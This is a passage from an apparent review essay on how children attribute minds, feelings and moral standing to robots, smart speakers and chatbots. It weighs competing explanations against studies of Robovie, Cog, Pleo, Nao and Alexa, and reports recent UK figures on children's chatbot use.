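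The word "refinement" is too flexible, because a defender of the view could apply it to any drop in attributions. Severson and Carlson limit its use by accepting that attributions disappearing with age would count against a new category. A fair test would compare how children judge a robot and a plain machine, such as a desktop computer. If older children who understand how the robot works come to judge it as they judge the computer, the view is wrong.

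### Uncertainty or a category

A child who gives an unusual mix of answers may not know what to say. When Kahn and colleagues asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent would not commit to either answer. One of the undecided said that Robovie was "half living, half not". The researchers tentatively read such answers as signs of a new category, but people also say "half and half" when they are unsure. When Andries and Robertson asked Scottish schoolchildren whether their smart speaker has feelings, those who answered "maybe" could have been placing it in a new category or could have been unsure.

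Percentages for a whole group can also make it look as if individual children combined the answers when they did not. In the Robovie figures, 60 per cent said that Robovie had feelings and only 14 per cent said it was living, so at least 46 per cent said it had feelings without calling it living. But most of these could have been among the 38 per cent who were undecided about whether it was living. The figures guarantee only that about 8 per cent said both that Robovie had feelings and that it was not living.

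The children's answers to the four questions about Robovie's mind were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of .86, where 1 is the maximum), and the children largely stood by their views when the interviewer challenged them. They were not guessing from one question to the next. But different children settled on different views, so if there is a new category, they do not yet agree about what belongs in it. The cluster analysis found one group (32 per cent) that granted Robovie a mind, friendship and moral standing, another (31 per cent) that granted it a mind and friendship but was lukewarm about its moral standing, and a third (28 per cent) that granted it little of any of these.

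Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, doubts that children's mixed answers call for a new category. Plants, germs and spirits also fall awkwardly between living beings and objects, and people have lived with plants and spirits for far longer than with robots. Young children are known to find plants hard to classify. Weisman adds that most older children and adults agree that robots are non-living machines. She suggests separating the question of what kind of thing a robot is from the question of what makes it behave as it does. A child can classify a robot as an ordinary machine and still explain its behaviour by its goals and memories, because those explanations work.

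Weisman's distinction suggests that researchers could learn more than interviews have shown so far by asking children about things they have never considered, such as whether a robot works less well at night. If children reason about the robot's mind exactly as they reason about a person's, they are borrowing what they know about people. If their answers differ in reliable ways, and different children give the same ones, there is a better case that they have an idea of robots as such. Asking the same children again some months later would help show whether their views are settled.

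The view would also be undermined if children were only pretending that robots have minds, as Severson and Carlson acknowledge. Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, compare the robots in children's lives to imaginary companions and to toys that children endow with personalities. Severson and Carlson see a difference, because a child invents a teddy bear's personality and can change it at will, while a robot comes with a personality built in. In 2010, Severson asked seven- and ten-year-olds whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel their touch. Those who attributed feelings or moral standing to Pleo said they were not pretending, while children who attributed them to a stuffed dog often admitted that they were.

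Kahn and colleagues concede that a person could talk and act for years as if a robot mattered without believing it. They compare such a person to a minister who preaches about God every Sunday though he has long doubted that God exists, and whose congregation could not tell this from his sermons.

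## The view that children respond socially without believing

A child may thank Alexa, hug a robot and call it a friend without believing that either has a mind. Some researchers think that most social behaviour towards machines is like this, in adults as well as children. On one account, people apply social habits to machines without thinking. On another, they play along with a character, as they do with a puppet.

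### Social habits

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond socially to computers and other media automatically and unconsciously. Psychologists often call this idea "computers as social actors". In one of Nass's experiments, a computer taught people facts in either a male or a female voice. Those who heard the male voice said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the reverse.

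Severson and Carlson describe other experiments in which adults warmed to a computer that flattered them, and gave more polite feedback about a computer tutor when the tutor asked for it than when they filled in a paper form. When asked, the same adults said it was inappropriate to attribute human traits to computers. Nass and Youngme Moon explain the mismatch as mindlessness, meaning that social cues trigger a familiar script and people consider what they are dealing with only when something makes them reflect. If that is right, a child who says sorry to Alexa is showing good manners, and the apology is poor evidence of what the child believes.

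Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, doubt that social responses to robots are automatic, because many people do not respond this way. Nearly all the children shook hands with Robovie, but only 78 per cent of people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall returned a robot's greeting, and only 40 per cent returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting in a laboratory. About half the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist at a university began with something like "hello", while the rest went straight to their query.

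Habit probably still plays some part. A commentary published with Clark and Fischer's article describes a man who taught the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike robot. In the second session he decided to speak to it mostly in single words, because he thought this would suit its learning program. But in the fifth session, when Deechee began saying "done" instead of naming a shape, he slipped into correcting it as if it were a toddler, telling it, "no, I say well done, you don't say done".

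### Robots as characters

Clark and Fischer propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character. They compare the robot to Michelangelo's *David*, which a visitor can see as a piece of Carrara marble, as a statue, or as David preparing to fight Goliath, without confusing the three. Similarly, someone playing football with Honda's humanoid robot Asimo can see metal and plastic, a figure shaped like a person, and a character called Asimo who kicks the ball. The player engages with the character while remaining aware of the machine.

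This would explain how people change their attitude to a robot so quickly. In one recording, an armless robot brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One woman raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, but moments later she talked to her companions in Danish in front of it, which would have been rude if the robot had been a person.

This view would also explain how people can have strong feelings about something they know is a machine. When 150 students watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, about a fifth of them cried. They were sad for a bereaved mother, though they knew she was played by the actress Sally Field. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo wrote in an online forum that he was a pal or part of the family, yet 75 per cent of their posts included words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". People discussing chatbots sometimes call this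 split "dual consciousness".

Clark and Fischer apply the theory to the Robovie interviews, in which most children said that Robovie had feelings and most also said that a person could sell it. Children may have been thinking of Robovie the character when they answered about feelings and Robovie the machine when they answered about selling. In that case the mixed answers are not evidence of a new category, because people are already used to making this distinction with puppets, plays and cartoons.

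Friedman and Tasimi (2023), in *The second-order problem of other minds*, reply that people also buy and sell pets, and hold owners responsible for the harm their animals do, without thinking that a dog depicts anything. The children may have thought of Robovie as a real agent with a limited mind and few rights. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023), in *Children's interactions with virtual assistants*, also think that children see one thing with a mixture of properties. They cite studies in which children aged six to ten thought a familiar voice assistant was intelligent and capable of friendship, while others said that such assistants cannot breathe and are not alive. These answers do not settle the matter, because "Alexa" is as ambiguous as "Robovie".

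The robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck argues that Clark and Fischer's theory has so many loosely connected parts that it is hard to test. He also thinks Clark and Fischer unfairly made Reeves and Nass look naive, since Reeves and Nass knew that people can cry at a film while knowing it is a film. Bartneck is right that the theory needs sharper predictions. To make them for children, researchers first need to know what children understand about pretending.

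### Pretending in childhood

Severson and Carlson distinguish between behaving *as* and behaving *as if*. A child who comforts a robot may think it is sad, or may be acting as if it were, as children do with dolls, and the behaviour can look the same in both cases.

Young children who respond socially to a robot could plausibly be pretending. Roughly two-thirds of children aged three to seven take part in imaginary play, which includes playing a character, having an invisible companion and giving a toy a personality. Clark and Fischer note that by three or four, children can step in and out of a game, saying "Pretend I'm a witch" one moment and speaking as the witch the next. They suggest that children include robots in this kind of play. But children do not distinguish fictional worlds in the way adults do until they are seven or older, and Clark and Fischer call it an open question what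 children understand about robots at each age. A five-year-old may start by playing with a robot's character and lose track of the difference between the character and the machine.

The children's ages also raise a problem for the idea that they are playing, as they do with dolls, when they say that robots have feelings. About a third of nine-year-olds report having an imaginary companion, but only 9 per cent of twelve-year-olds do. Kahn and colleagues found no such drop between these ages when they asked whether Robovie had feelings. However, adults still enjoy films after they have given up imaginary friends, so twelve-year-olds could be playing along as a film audience does.

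Children might also sincerely believe in a character because adults vouch for it. Severson and Carlson write that children understand from about the age of four that fictional characters are not real, but that many still believe in Santa Claus, largely because adults encourage them to. If an adult introduces a robot by name and talks to it politely, children may see it more like Santa Claus than like Batman, whom they know to be fictional.

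### Showing children how a robot works

In the summer of 2001, researchers at MIT introduced sixty children to two humanoid robots. Kismet was a head with large eyes, movable lips and a babbling voice. Cog was a torso that turned to look at people and copied their arm movements. Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues give the children's ages as eight to thirteen in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, although several of the children they describe were five, six or seven.

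Brian Scassellati, Cog's chief developer, thought it wrong to let children go home believing that Cog was a living creature. After thirty of them had played with Cog, he explained how it processed information, showed them its computers and the monitors displaying its camera feeds, and let them control its movements. The team expected this to change how the children saw Cog, but it had "very little visible effect". The children found the explanation interesting and went on treating Cog as a companion. Turkle and colleagues compare the explanation to telling a child that a best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions, which may be true but has no bearing on the friendship.

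A nine-year-old named Blair first said Cog was alive because it moved on its own. She then moved it from a computer, and a researcher gently pointed out the contradiction. Blair said it had felt more alive this time, "maybe because this time I got to move it". She also thought Cog's missing arm had hurt its feelings.

The result is a problem for the view that children only lack knowledge, since Blair had seen the machinery and operated it. It less clearly supports the view that children respond without believing. On that view, we would expect Blair to treat Cog as a friend but describe it as a machine when asked, and she said that it was alive. Someone who thinks that children are forming a new category could reasonably cite her case as evidence, because she knew about the mechanism and did not think it ruled out feelings.

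Some of the other children do seem to have been playing. Six-year-old Samantha made Kismet a clay birthday cake, asked whether it was good and, when Kismet did not answer, replied "Yep!" for it. But eight-year-old Jonathan had hoped for a robot friend to whom he could tell his secrets, and when Kismet went quiet, he concluded that it liked his brothers better. Children do not usually make up games to feel rejected, so his conclusion looks more like belief than play.

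The study was exploratory. The researchers did not count how many children changed their minds, and no group played with Cog twice without the explanation. They also mention a few children who had approached the robots from the start as objects to understand, an attitude that Scassellati's demonstration strengthened. Adults treated the robots socially too. Scassellati himself asked one girl whether she wanted to dance with the robot. A child who hears an engineer talk like that has some reason to think the mechanical explanation is not the whole story.

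### Telling pretence from belief

The simplest test is to ask children whether they really think the robot has feelings or are just pretending. But Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may have little insight into whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, so their reports may be incomplete or wrong. A child may also insist that it is real as part of a game. Severson and Carlson suggest asking children to sort robots, people and dolls into "pretend", "real" or both, so that the question is about the robot rather than their own state of mind.

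One suggested test is whether the children who are best at pretending attribute the most humanlike qualities to robots. Clark and Fischer cite a 2018 study by Severson and Woodard, which found that children who engage in more role play are more willing to attribute these qualities to animals and to artefacts such as robots. This could be evidence of pretence, but these children might also sincerely see more minds around them. Children with imaginary companions tend to do better on theory-of-mind tasks, perhaps because pretending and understanding other people both involve imagining another point of view.

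*People, Robots, and Dolls* (Garmon, Sweezy and Severson, 2026) examined the mental states that children attribute to a human, a robot or a doll. Children with better false-belief understanding attributed more mental states when they had a motive to share true beliefs. A child who wants to tell the truth should stop pretending, so the result suggests that the attributions were sincere, if it holds for the robot as well as the human.

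Researchers can also separate pretence from belief by testing what children will give up for a robot. Friedman and Tasimi observe that people hold back when they are pretending. Children do not bite into plastic fruit, and cinema audiences do not try to stop a murder on the screen. A child who would give up something valuable to spare a robot distress is probably not just playing. The donation task that Reinecke and colleagues used comes close to this test, though some children gave tokens to a rock.

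Friedman and Tasimi add that making a real sacrifice for a robot suggests belief, but declining to make one does not prove pretence, because the child may believe that the robot has a mind that matters only a little. So the children's silence when the experimenter took Robovie to the closet does not show that they were playing along, especially as Kahn and colleagues did not stage the scene with a person for comparison. The philosophers Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar argue that feelings about fiction do not usually drive people to act, whereas some people's feelings about robots do. They think the depiction theory can accommodate this with some further explanation.

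Comparing a robot with a toy that children certainly pretend with avoids some of these difficulties. *Children's Understanding of Robots*, a conference poster by Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), reports on 90 children aged five, seven and nine who were each given the robot dinosaur Pleo and a stuffed animal puppet. The children fed each one a leaf, petted it and played tug-of-war with it, then played freely for up to five minutes and answered 17 questions about it. On average they spent 39 per cent of their time with the puppet making it move or act, compared with 7 per cent of their time with Pleo. They spent 23 per cent of their time with Pleo trying to get it to respond to them. They also credited Pleo with more life, perception and thought than the puppet. Barker and colleagues conclude that the children were not simply pretending with the robot.

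This is good evidence that children do not treat a robot as they treat a doll. It is weaker evidence against Clark and Fischer, because Pleo moves by itself and leaves the child little to animate. Someone chatting with Kermit the Frog does not operate the puppet either, but still plays along. A puppet that an adult operates in front of the child would test Clark and Fischer's theory better than a doll. If children tried just as hard to get a response from that puppet, and said just as firmly that it had feelings, Barker and colleagues' results would not show that children believe anything special about robots.

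The children also gave the puppet fairly high moral standing, though less than they gave Pleo. So a child who says it is wrong to mistreat a robot may still think of it as only a toy.

### What a lesson could change

If children's social behaviour towards machines is a habit, a lesson on how Alexa works should not change it much, because the voice that triggers the habit is still there. Giving Alexa a flatter voice and fewer jokes would probably change it more. If children are playing along with a character, they can stop when they like, but they would learn nothing new from a lesson that Alexa is a machine.

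On either account, a lesson may still change what children say about the machine. A child who said that Alexa was sad may have meant the character, and may learn from the lesson that adults are asking about the machine. An evaluation based only on interviews would then count the lesson as a success, even though the children still said please to Alexa and told it about their day. Researchers therefore need to measure how children treat the machine as well as what they say about it. Evidence that a lesson changed children's behaviour by changing their beliefs would count against this view.

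Playing along can also have real consequences. Clark and Fischer point out that when the robot Asimo kicks a ball back, the ball really moves, even though the character is imaginary. Similarly, a child who tells a chatbot a secret as part of a game has still revealed it.

The main objection to this view is that many children defend their attributions when questioned. The adults in Nass's experiments denied thinking of the computer as humanlike when asked, but Blair and most of the children who met Robovie did not back down. Clark and Fischer could say that such children are still talking about the character. But a theatregoer who says that Polonius is dead will readily agree that the actor is fine, and Blair did not make a similar distinction when the researcher gave her the chance.

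The same child could respond socially to a machine out of belief at one age and without believing at another. A six-year-old might lower their voice because they believe Alexa minds being shouted at, and still do it at sixteen out of habit.

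## What children attribute to robots and smart speakers, and how this changes with age

Children's ideas about machines change a great deal between preschool and secondary school. The three views lead to different predictions about this change. If children lack knowledge, they should attribute fewer humanlike traits overall to machines as they get older. If they are forming a new category, some of those traits should last. If they respond without believing, their manners towards Alexa might not change. Flanagan and colleagues made the most useful comparison for testing these predictions, because they asked 127 children aged four to eleven the same questions about three very different machines.

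### Alexa, the Roomba and Nao

The children watched a video of each machine, about twenty seconds long. The Roomba crossed a bedroom carpet and turned when it met furniture, Alexa answered a man's questions, and Nao recited a passage from a film and gestured. Most children already knew Alexa (82 per cent) and the Roomba (69 per cent), but only 11 per cent knew Nao. An experimenter then asked about each machine's thoughts, emotions and bodily sensations. For example, the experimenter asked whether Nao would feel hungry if it had not eaten breakfast.

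The researchers used factor analysis to sort the questions into three groups, then averaged the answers within each group. The children also said whether each machine was more like a computer or a person, and by how much.

| Average score | Roomba | Alexa | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, such as hunger and pain (0 to 3) | 0.35 | about the same as the Roomba | 0.83 |
| Mind, such as thinking (0 to 3) | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
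| Moral treatment: not okay to hit or yell at it (0 to 3) | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| More like a computer (0) or a person (5) | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.08 |

(The manuscript gives Alexa the same experience average as Nao, evidently a misprint, because the statistical tests put Alexa level with the Roomba and well below Nao.)

On average, children scored even Nao below 1 ("a little bit") for hunger, pain and fear. They credited Alexa, which has no face and cannot move, with about as much of a mind as Nao. In Duke University's *'Roomba is like your pet and Alexa is like your friend'*, Tamar Kushnir explains that children see the Roomba as something like a pet because it moves and reacts but does not communicate, and Alexa as something like a friend because it talks.

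Teresa Flanagan told Duke University that children thought Alexa had emotions, although its average score for experience was low. The low score does not rule this out, because "getting upset" grouped with thinking for Alexa. A child who thought Alexa got upset therefore raised its score for mind instead.

Attributions of experience fell by 0.18 to 0.25 of a point with each year of age, most steeply for the robot Nao, and attributions of mind fell by 0.16. If the decline is linear, Nao's average experience score would be about 1.7 among four-year-olds and about zero among eleven-year-olds. Scores for moral treatment started much higher and fell by 0.14 a year, so eleven-year-olds would still average about 1.4.

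However, age made no difference to whether children thought the machines were more like computers or people. All three machines fell on the computer side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Younger children attributed more feeling to the machines than older children did, but they didn't think the machines were any more like people, so it would be wrong to say that four-year-olds mistake robots for humans.

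The researchers also described accidents in which the Roomba or Nao ran over someone's toe, or Alexa or Nao said something that made a person cry. Only 7 per cent of children thought that Nao had hurt the toe on purpose, and 3 per cent thought so of the Roomba, but 82 per cent said that Nao could have chosen not to, and 74 per cent said so of the Roomba. Children accepted at around eight that a program limits what a machine can do, but only at around ten that it may stop a machine from avoiding harm. Some of the younger children may have meant only that a Roomba can turn away from obstacles, which they had just watched it do.

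### Smart speakers at home

In a 2021 study by Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch, children aged six to ten thought a familiar voice assistant was intelligent and could be a friend. According to Andries and Robertson's summary of the results, the older children were less inclined to attribute social and emotional qualities to it. The Digital Wellness Lab (2024) compares such answers to parasocial relationships, the one-way attachments people form with television characters.

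Younger children attribute more to robots and smart speakers than older children do. Hamzagic's *Alexa, are you real?* reports that Ying Xu and Mark Warschauer (2020) interviewed children aged three to six. At least 85 per cent thought that a smart speaker had mental abilities, and at least 65 per cent thought that it had emotional ones, such as liking things. Most of the children also knew that it was a device, and said that it had these abilities because people had programmed it. This is a problem for the view that children attribute such abilities to machines only because they lack knowledge, since these children knew about the programmers and still thought the speaker had the abilities.

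Andries and Robertson surveyed 166 children aged eight to eleven at two Scottish schools in 2022, and interviewed 28 children aged six to eleven in small groups. Of the children surveyed, 92 per cent had a smart speaker at home. Asked what Alexa is, 82 per cent chose "artificial intelligence" and 1 per cent chose "human", but the children were less sure what it can do.

| Percentage of children | Yes | Maybe | No |
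|---|---|---|---|
| It is smart | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| It can make decisions | 33 | 40 | 27 |
| It can think for itself | 29 | 39 | 32 |
| It has feelings | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| It can feel offended | 23 | 50 | 27 |
| It chooses to do things | 13 | 32 | 55 |

"Making decisions" and "choosing to do things" mean nearly the same to an adult, but a third of the children said yes to one and only 13 per cent to the other. Differences of ten or twenty percentage points between studies may therefore come from the wording alone.

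Children's answers did not change steadily with age. About 40 per cent of both the eight-year-olds and the eleven-year-olds said that the speaker had no feelings, while the nine- and ten-year-olds were mostly unsure. The eleven-year-olds were the most likely to call Alexa smart, although they also knew that its answers were not always right. Andries and Robertson write that younger children were more inclined to think that a smart speaker might feel left out of a conversation, but Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings* reports the opposite, with 38 per cent of eight-year-olds and 73 per cent of eleven-year-olds thinking so.

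The interviews help explain why many children answered "maybe". Some thought it safer to behave as if the speaker had feelings, in case there was "someone inside" to offend. One girl had seen a video about animals' emotions and concluded that people underestimate them, so she gave smart speakers the benefit of the doubt. These children were being careful because they were unsure. They did not believe that Alexa has feelings, nor did they have a settled idea of it as a new kind of thing.

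Children also disagreed about how the speaker works. One ten-year-old was puzzled that Alexa knew so much when it was only six years old. An older boy explained it fairly accurately in terms of microphones and a "giant dictionary of audio examples". A nine-year-old believed that people at computers listen to each question and type the reply, and said "that's why Alexa doesn't think for itself". The nine-year-old was wrong about how Alexa works but did not credit it with a mind, so a child can know very little about a machine without anthropomorphising it.

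### How much a robot's appearance matters

Alexa talks and NAO has a face, so comparing them cannot show which feature children respond to. Manzi and colleagues used pictures to test the effect of appearance alone. They analysed the answers of 144 Italian children aged five, seven and nine, each of whom judged a person and one of two robots. Half saw NAO, the same small humanoid that the American children judged, and half saw Robovie, the handless, wheeled robot from the closet experiment. A database that rates more than 200 humanoid robots on their likeness to people gives NAO a score of about 45 out of 100, and Robovie and similar robots scores between 27 and 31.

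On average, the children attributed 2.7 of the five abilities in each group of questions to the robots and 4.6 to the person. They attributed more abilities to NAO than to Robovie. The five-year-olds attributed more abilities to the robots than the seven- and nine-year-olds did, and the two older groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The five-year-olds thought that NAO could perceive and know more than Robovie, but otherwise judged the two robots alike. The older children credited NAO with more of everything except imagination, which children of all ages largely reserved for the person. So the older children attributed less to robots overall but paid more attention to how a robot looks. This is not quite what we would expect if they were learning how robots work, because having hands is not evidence that a robot can be sad. An older child might reason that a more elaborate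 body comes with a more advanced program, but Manzi and colleagues did not ask the children for their reasons.

The five-year-olds were also less likely than older children to say that NAO could be angry, sad or afraid, though they readily said it could have pleasant feelings. Manzi and colleagues suggest that young children see NAO as a good playmate.

In the American survey by Festerling and colleagues, looking human made little difference to how children rated a machine. Humanoid robots averaged 2.01 out of 5 for intelligence and desktop computers 2.11. On the psychological questions, humanoid robots averaged 0.85 and voice assistants 0.78. Neither difference was significant. The most likely explanation is that children judge an unfamiliar machine by its looks, because they know nothing else about it, and a familiar one by what it does. Most of the American children had used computers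 and voice assistants, whereas a child shown a picture of Robovie learns little about it except its shape.

### One memory or two

A child who says that Alexa "knows" something could mean many different things, so Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, asked children to predict what a smart speaker would do. They adapted the false-belief task, replacing Sally and her marble with a speaker and a favourite song.

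In a series of videos, a man named Scotty talks to two Google Home speakers in different rooms of a house. Both are called Paisia and have the same voice. In the office, Scotty tells Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus" and asks to hear it, and the speaker plays it. In the dining room, he tells the other Paisia that his favourite is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", and that speaker plays it. He then returns to the office and asks the first Paisia for his favourite song. The video stops, and the child predicts which song will play. Other children watched the same script with two women, both named Paisia, who played the songs on their phones.

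The two versions have different correct answers. The woman in the office did not hear the second conversation, so she should play "The Wheels on the Bus". Connected speakers in one home can draw on the same stored information, so the speaker in the office should play "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". People don't share memories, so a child who reasons about the speakers as if they were people will get the answer wrong. Tending to agree with adults or wanting to be polite about Alexa would not produce the right answer either. The task is therefore a good test of whether children understand that networked machines, unlike people, can share what they have stored.

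Dietz and colleagues first gave the task to 57 adults. Most who saw the women chose the first song, and most who saw the speakers chose the second. Owning several connected speakers made no difference, so the adults had probably learned about shared accounts in other ways.

The researchers then tested 131 children aged three to eight over video calls. The children's answers about the women matched their scores on ordinary false-belief questions, which suggests that the task measures an understanding of belief. They answered much the same way about the speakers, and by age five they expected each speaker to remember only what Scotty had told it.

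A three-year-old who does not yet understand false beliefs will tend to choose the second song in both versions, because it is now Scotty's favourite. That is also the adult answer for the speakers, so the youngest children can be right without understanding networks. Children's accuracy about the speakers should therefore get worse as they learn about other people's beliefs, and improve only when they learn about networks. Dietz and colleagues found the decline, but only a hint of the improvement, which appeared from about age seven among children with connected speakers at home and was not statistically significant. With about eleven children of each age in each version, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

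The children who chose the first song did not know that the speakers share a memory, but their mistake does not show whether they thought the speakers had minds. A child who thought of the speakers as two tape recorders would also choose the first song, because a tape recorder plays back only what someone recorded on it. The results therefore do not establish Dietz and colleagues' conclusion that children begin by reasoning about conversational AI as they reason about people. Dietz and colleagues also asked the children to explain their choices, which could help tell whether a child was thinking of a person or a tape recorder, but they report only the choices.

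Some older children do know that speakers are connected. A ten-year-old in Andries and Robertson's interviews worried that secrets told to one Alexa would travel to others through the Amazon network. But *Young Children and Voice Search*, a review of children's use of voice technology, describes earlier studies in which 12- to 16-year-olds believed that a single computer stored the whole internet. So it is not surprising that eight-year-olds rarely gave the adult answer.

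### Age, experience and birth cohort

A nine-year-old may attribute less to a robot than a five-year-old does for several reasons. One is development, including changes in how children understand living things and other people. Another is experience with the machines. A third is when the child was born. Children born in 2016 have had talking speakers around them since infancy, while those born in 2008 were toddlers or older when the first voice assistants went on sale between 2011 and 2013.

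A study that tests all its children in the same year cannot separate age from cohort, because every older child was also born earlier. Flanagan and colleagues finished their interviews in 2020. Their four-year-olds may have attributed more to machines because of their age, in which case they will think like the study's eleven-year-olds when they reach eleven. Or they may have done so because they were born into a world of talking machines, and may keep these ideas for life. Festerling and Siraj expect cohort changes of this kind.

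Researchers could separate the effects of age from those of changing technology by asking eight-year-olds the same questions in, say, 2010, 2020 and 2030. Following one group of children as they grow up would help less, because the machines change too. A child who talked to a scripted Alexa at four may be talking to a language-model chatbot at ten.

The closest thing to a comparison across cohorts is a survey by Festerling and colleagues, who adapted a task that Bernstein and Crowley had used with children born about a decade earlier. They replaced some of the machines, reworded several questions, and surveyed children aged seven to eleven, whereas Bernstein and Crowley's participants were four to seven, so they rightly call their study an extension rather than a replication. They also looked for a cohort effect indirectly. They argue that if growing up with voice assistants changes a generation's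 ideas, the children in that generation with the most exposure should think differently from those with the least. The difference they found was very small.

There is better evidence that attributions can decline with age even without exposure to technology. In the 1920s, Piaget found that animism faded with age among children who had never encountered a robot. Flanagan and colleagues also cite studies in which older children attributed fewer human abilities to animals and spirits than younger ones did. However, the decline may not always continue into adulthood. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* reports no difference between children and adults on whether Alexa seems like a real person, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

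Familiarity with a particular device explains little of the age pattern. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, attributions of experience fell most steeply with age for Nao, the machine that almost none of the children had seen before. Girouard (2021) likewise reports in *Is the Device Always Right?* that four- and five-year-olds credited a voice assistant with more humanlike characteristics than seven- and eight-year-olds did, although neither group had used it before.

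Experience with machines in general is harder to rule out. Older children in Flanagan and colleagues' study had encountered more kinds of technology, but the number of kinds was unrelated to children's answers once the researchers controlled for age. This measure was crude because parents reported only which kinds of device their child had encountered, not how often or for what. Festerling and colleagues measured exposure in more detail, and could examine it separately from age because the two were unrelated in their sample. More exposure was not associated with lower attributions. In Scotland, the older children reported using their smart speakers less often than the younger ones did.

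None of these studies assigned devices to families at random, so families who buy smart speakers may differ from others in ways that affect the results. But the results agree well enough to suggest that using a device does little to reduce what children attribute to it. Learning how it works may do more. Some of the older Scottish children recalled a school lesson in which they had to write exact instructions for making a jam sandwich, and used that lesson to work out what Alexa could do.

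### Evidence from more than one country

American and Italian children both attribute less to robots as they get older, although the researchers used different questions and showed the robots in different ways. The Scottish results are more mixed, but the youngest children who filled in the questionnaire were eight. If most of the decline happens earlier, as the Italian results suggest, the Scottish study would have missed most of it.

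Festerling and Siraj observed 27 German children aged six to ten with voice assistants. As Andries and Robertson describe it, some children said "please" and "thank you", but more were unfriendly or even aggressive, and one called the device "you stupid thing". The children took its constant readiness to answer as a sign that it was not human, since a person has the right to stay silent or ignore someone. The American children said it was not okay to yell at Alexa. These results don't establish a cultural difference, because the German researchers watched what children did, while the American researchers asked what they thought was right. Most of the Scottish children in Andries and Robertson's study also disapproved of rudeness to Alexa, though some admitted telling it to shut up.

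All these children live in wealthy Western countries. In the American study, 76 per cent were white and 91 per cent had a main carer with a college degree, and neither of the Scottish schools was in a deprived area. Flanagan and colleagues note that ideas about what counts as an agent vary between cultures, so the decline may differ where adults readily attribute thoughts to plants or spirits.

### Which view the age pattern favours

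Older children are less likely to say that a machine feels or chooses, but they still call it smart. Festerling and colleagues found that nine- to eleven-year-olds attributed more intelligence to voice assistants than seven- and eight-year-olds did, and the oldest Scottish children were the most likely to call Alexa smart.

As children get older, they still call machines intelligent but attribute fewer feelings to them. By eleven, the American children credited even Nao with almost no hunger, pain or fear. The idea that something not alive could have feelings was the unusual part of the proposed new category. A well-informed adult may also call a computer intelligent without needing a new category for it, so the fact that children keep this trait and drop others is not clear evidence that they are refining one.

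The view that children respond socially to machines without believing the machines have minds is harder to test with these studies, which mostly record what children say. This view does not explain why sincere-sounding attributions are common at four and rare at eleven. It may explain why eleven-year-olds who deny that a machine can feel still say it is not okay to yell at one, though they may also be thinking of the cost of replacing it.

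The age pattern therefore supports the view that children misjudge machines because they know too little about them, at least when judging whether machines feel or choose. The support is modest because none of these studies compared children of the same age who understood the machines well with those who did not, which would be a stronger test.

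## Whether language-model chatbots change the picture

Most of the evidence that children attribute less of a mind to machines as they get older comes from studies of devices with scripted replies. The American children who judged Alexa, the Roomba and Nao did so about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An eleven-year-old who was sure that Nao could not feel hungry had not yet used a machine that could ask how her exam went and say it had been worried. If fluent conversation persuades children that a machine has a mind, the decline with age could slow or stop.

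### What language-model chatbots do that older devices did not

Children could talk with toys such as Mattel's Hello Barbie before toys used language models, but Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, describe that doll's AI as constrained and task-specific. A toy with a language model can follow a child's conversation from dinosaurs to a dead goldfish and back. According to *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), generative AI mainly adds open-ended dialogue, made-up stories and replies that adapt to the conversation.

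Many of these products also store details from earlier conversations. A toy that uses the name of a friend the child mentioned last week gives the impression of a continuing relationship, while a smart speaker that handles each request separately does not. Alexa already said "I", but a chatbot can answer any question about itself in the first person, including what its favourite food is and whether it gets lonely. It can also express sympathy that fits what the child has just said.

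As with smart speakers, these abilities are better evidence of agency than of experience. A child who thinks a chatbot understands more than Alexa does may have noticed a real difference. But a chatbot saying "That must have hurt" is poor evidence that it feels anything, and a child has no easy way to know that a model trained on enough human writing will produce the phrase whether or not it has feelings.

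Robovie did several of these things in 2012, but only because a hidden operator controlled it. When the interviewer raised this possibility, most of the children did not believe it. Children who think nobody is typing a chatbot's replies are right, so the objection that Kahn's team gave children a false premise does not apply to chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, though, Robovie had a body and shook hands.

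### How many children use them

In the UK, children now use chatbots more than adults do, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom's announcement of its latest survey. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from Children of the Digital Age, reports that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged eight to seventeen and their parents in August and September 2026, and that 81 per cent of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53 per cent had used one for schoolwork and 9 per cent for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35 per cent of the young users used one daily, and that 64 per cent of adults had used a chatbot. However, it gives the 81 per cent figure for ages eleven to seventeen, which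 would leave use among eight- to ten-year-olds unclear.

Figures from other surveys are lower, probably in part because the questions differed. In May, Ofcom (2026) reported that 56 per cent of children aged eight to seventeen used AI, and that 11 per cent had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Forrest's (2026) *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* reports a poll of 2,087 teenagers in which 60 per cent said they currently used generative AI. Just over half had used it for homework or coursework, up from 29 per cent in 2023.

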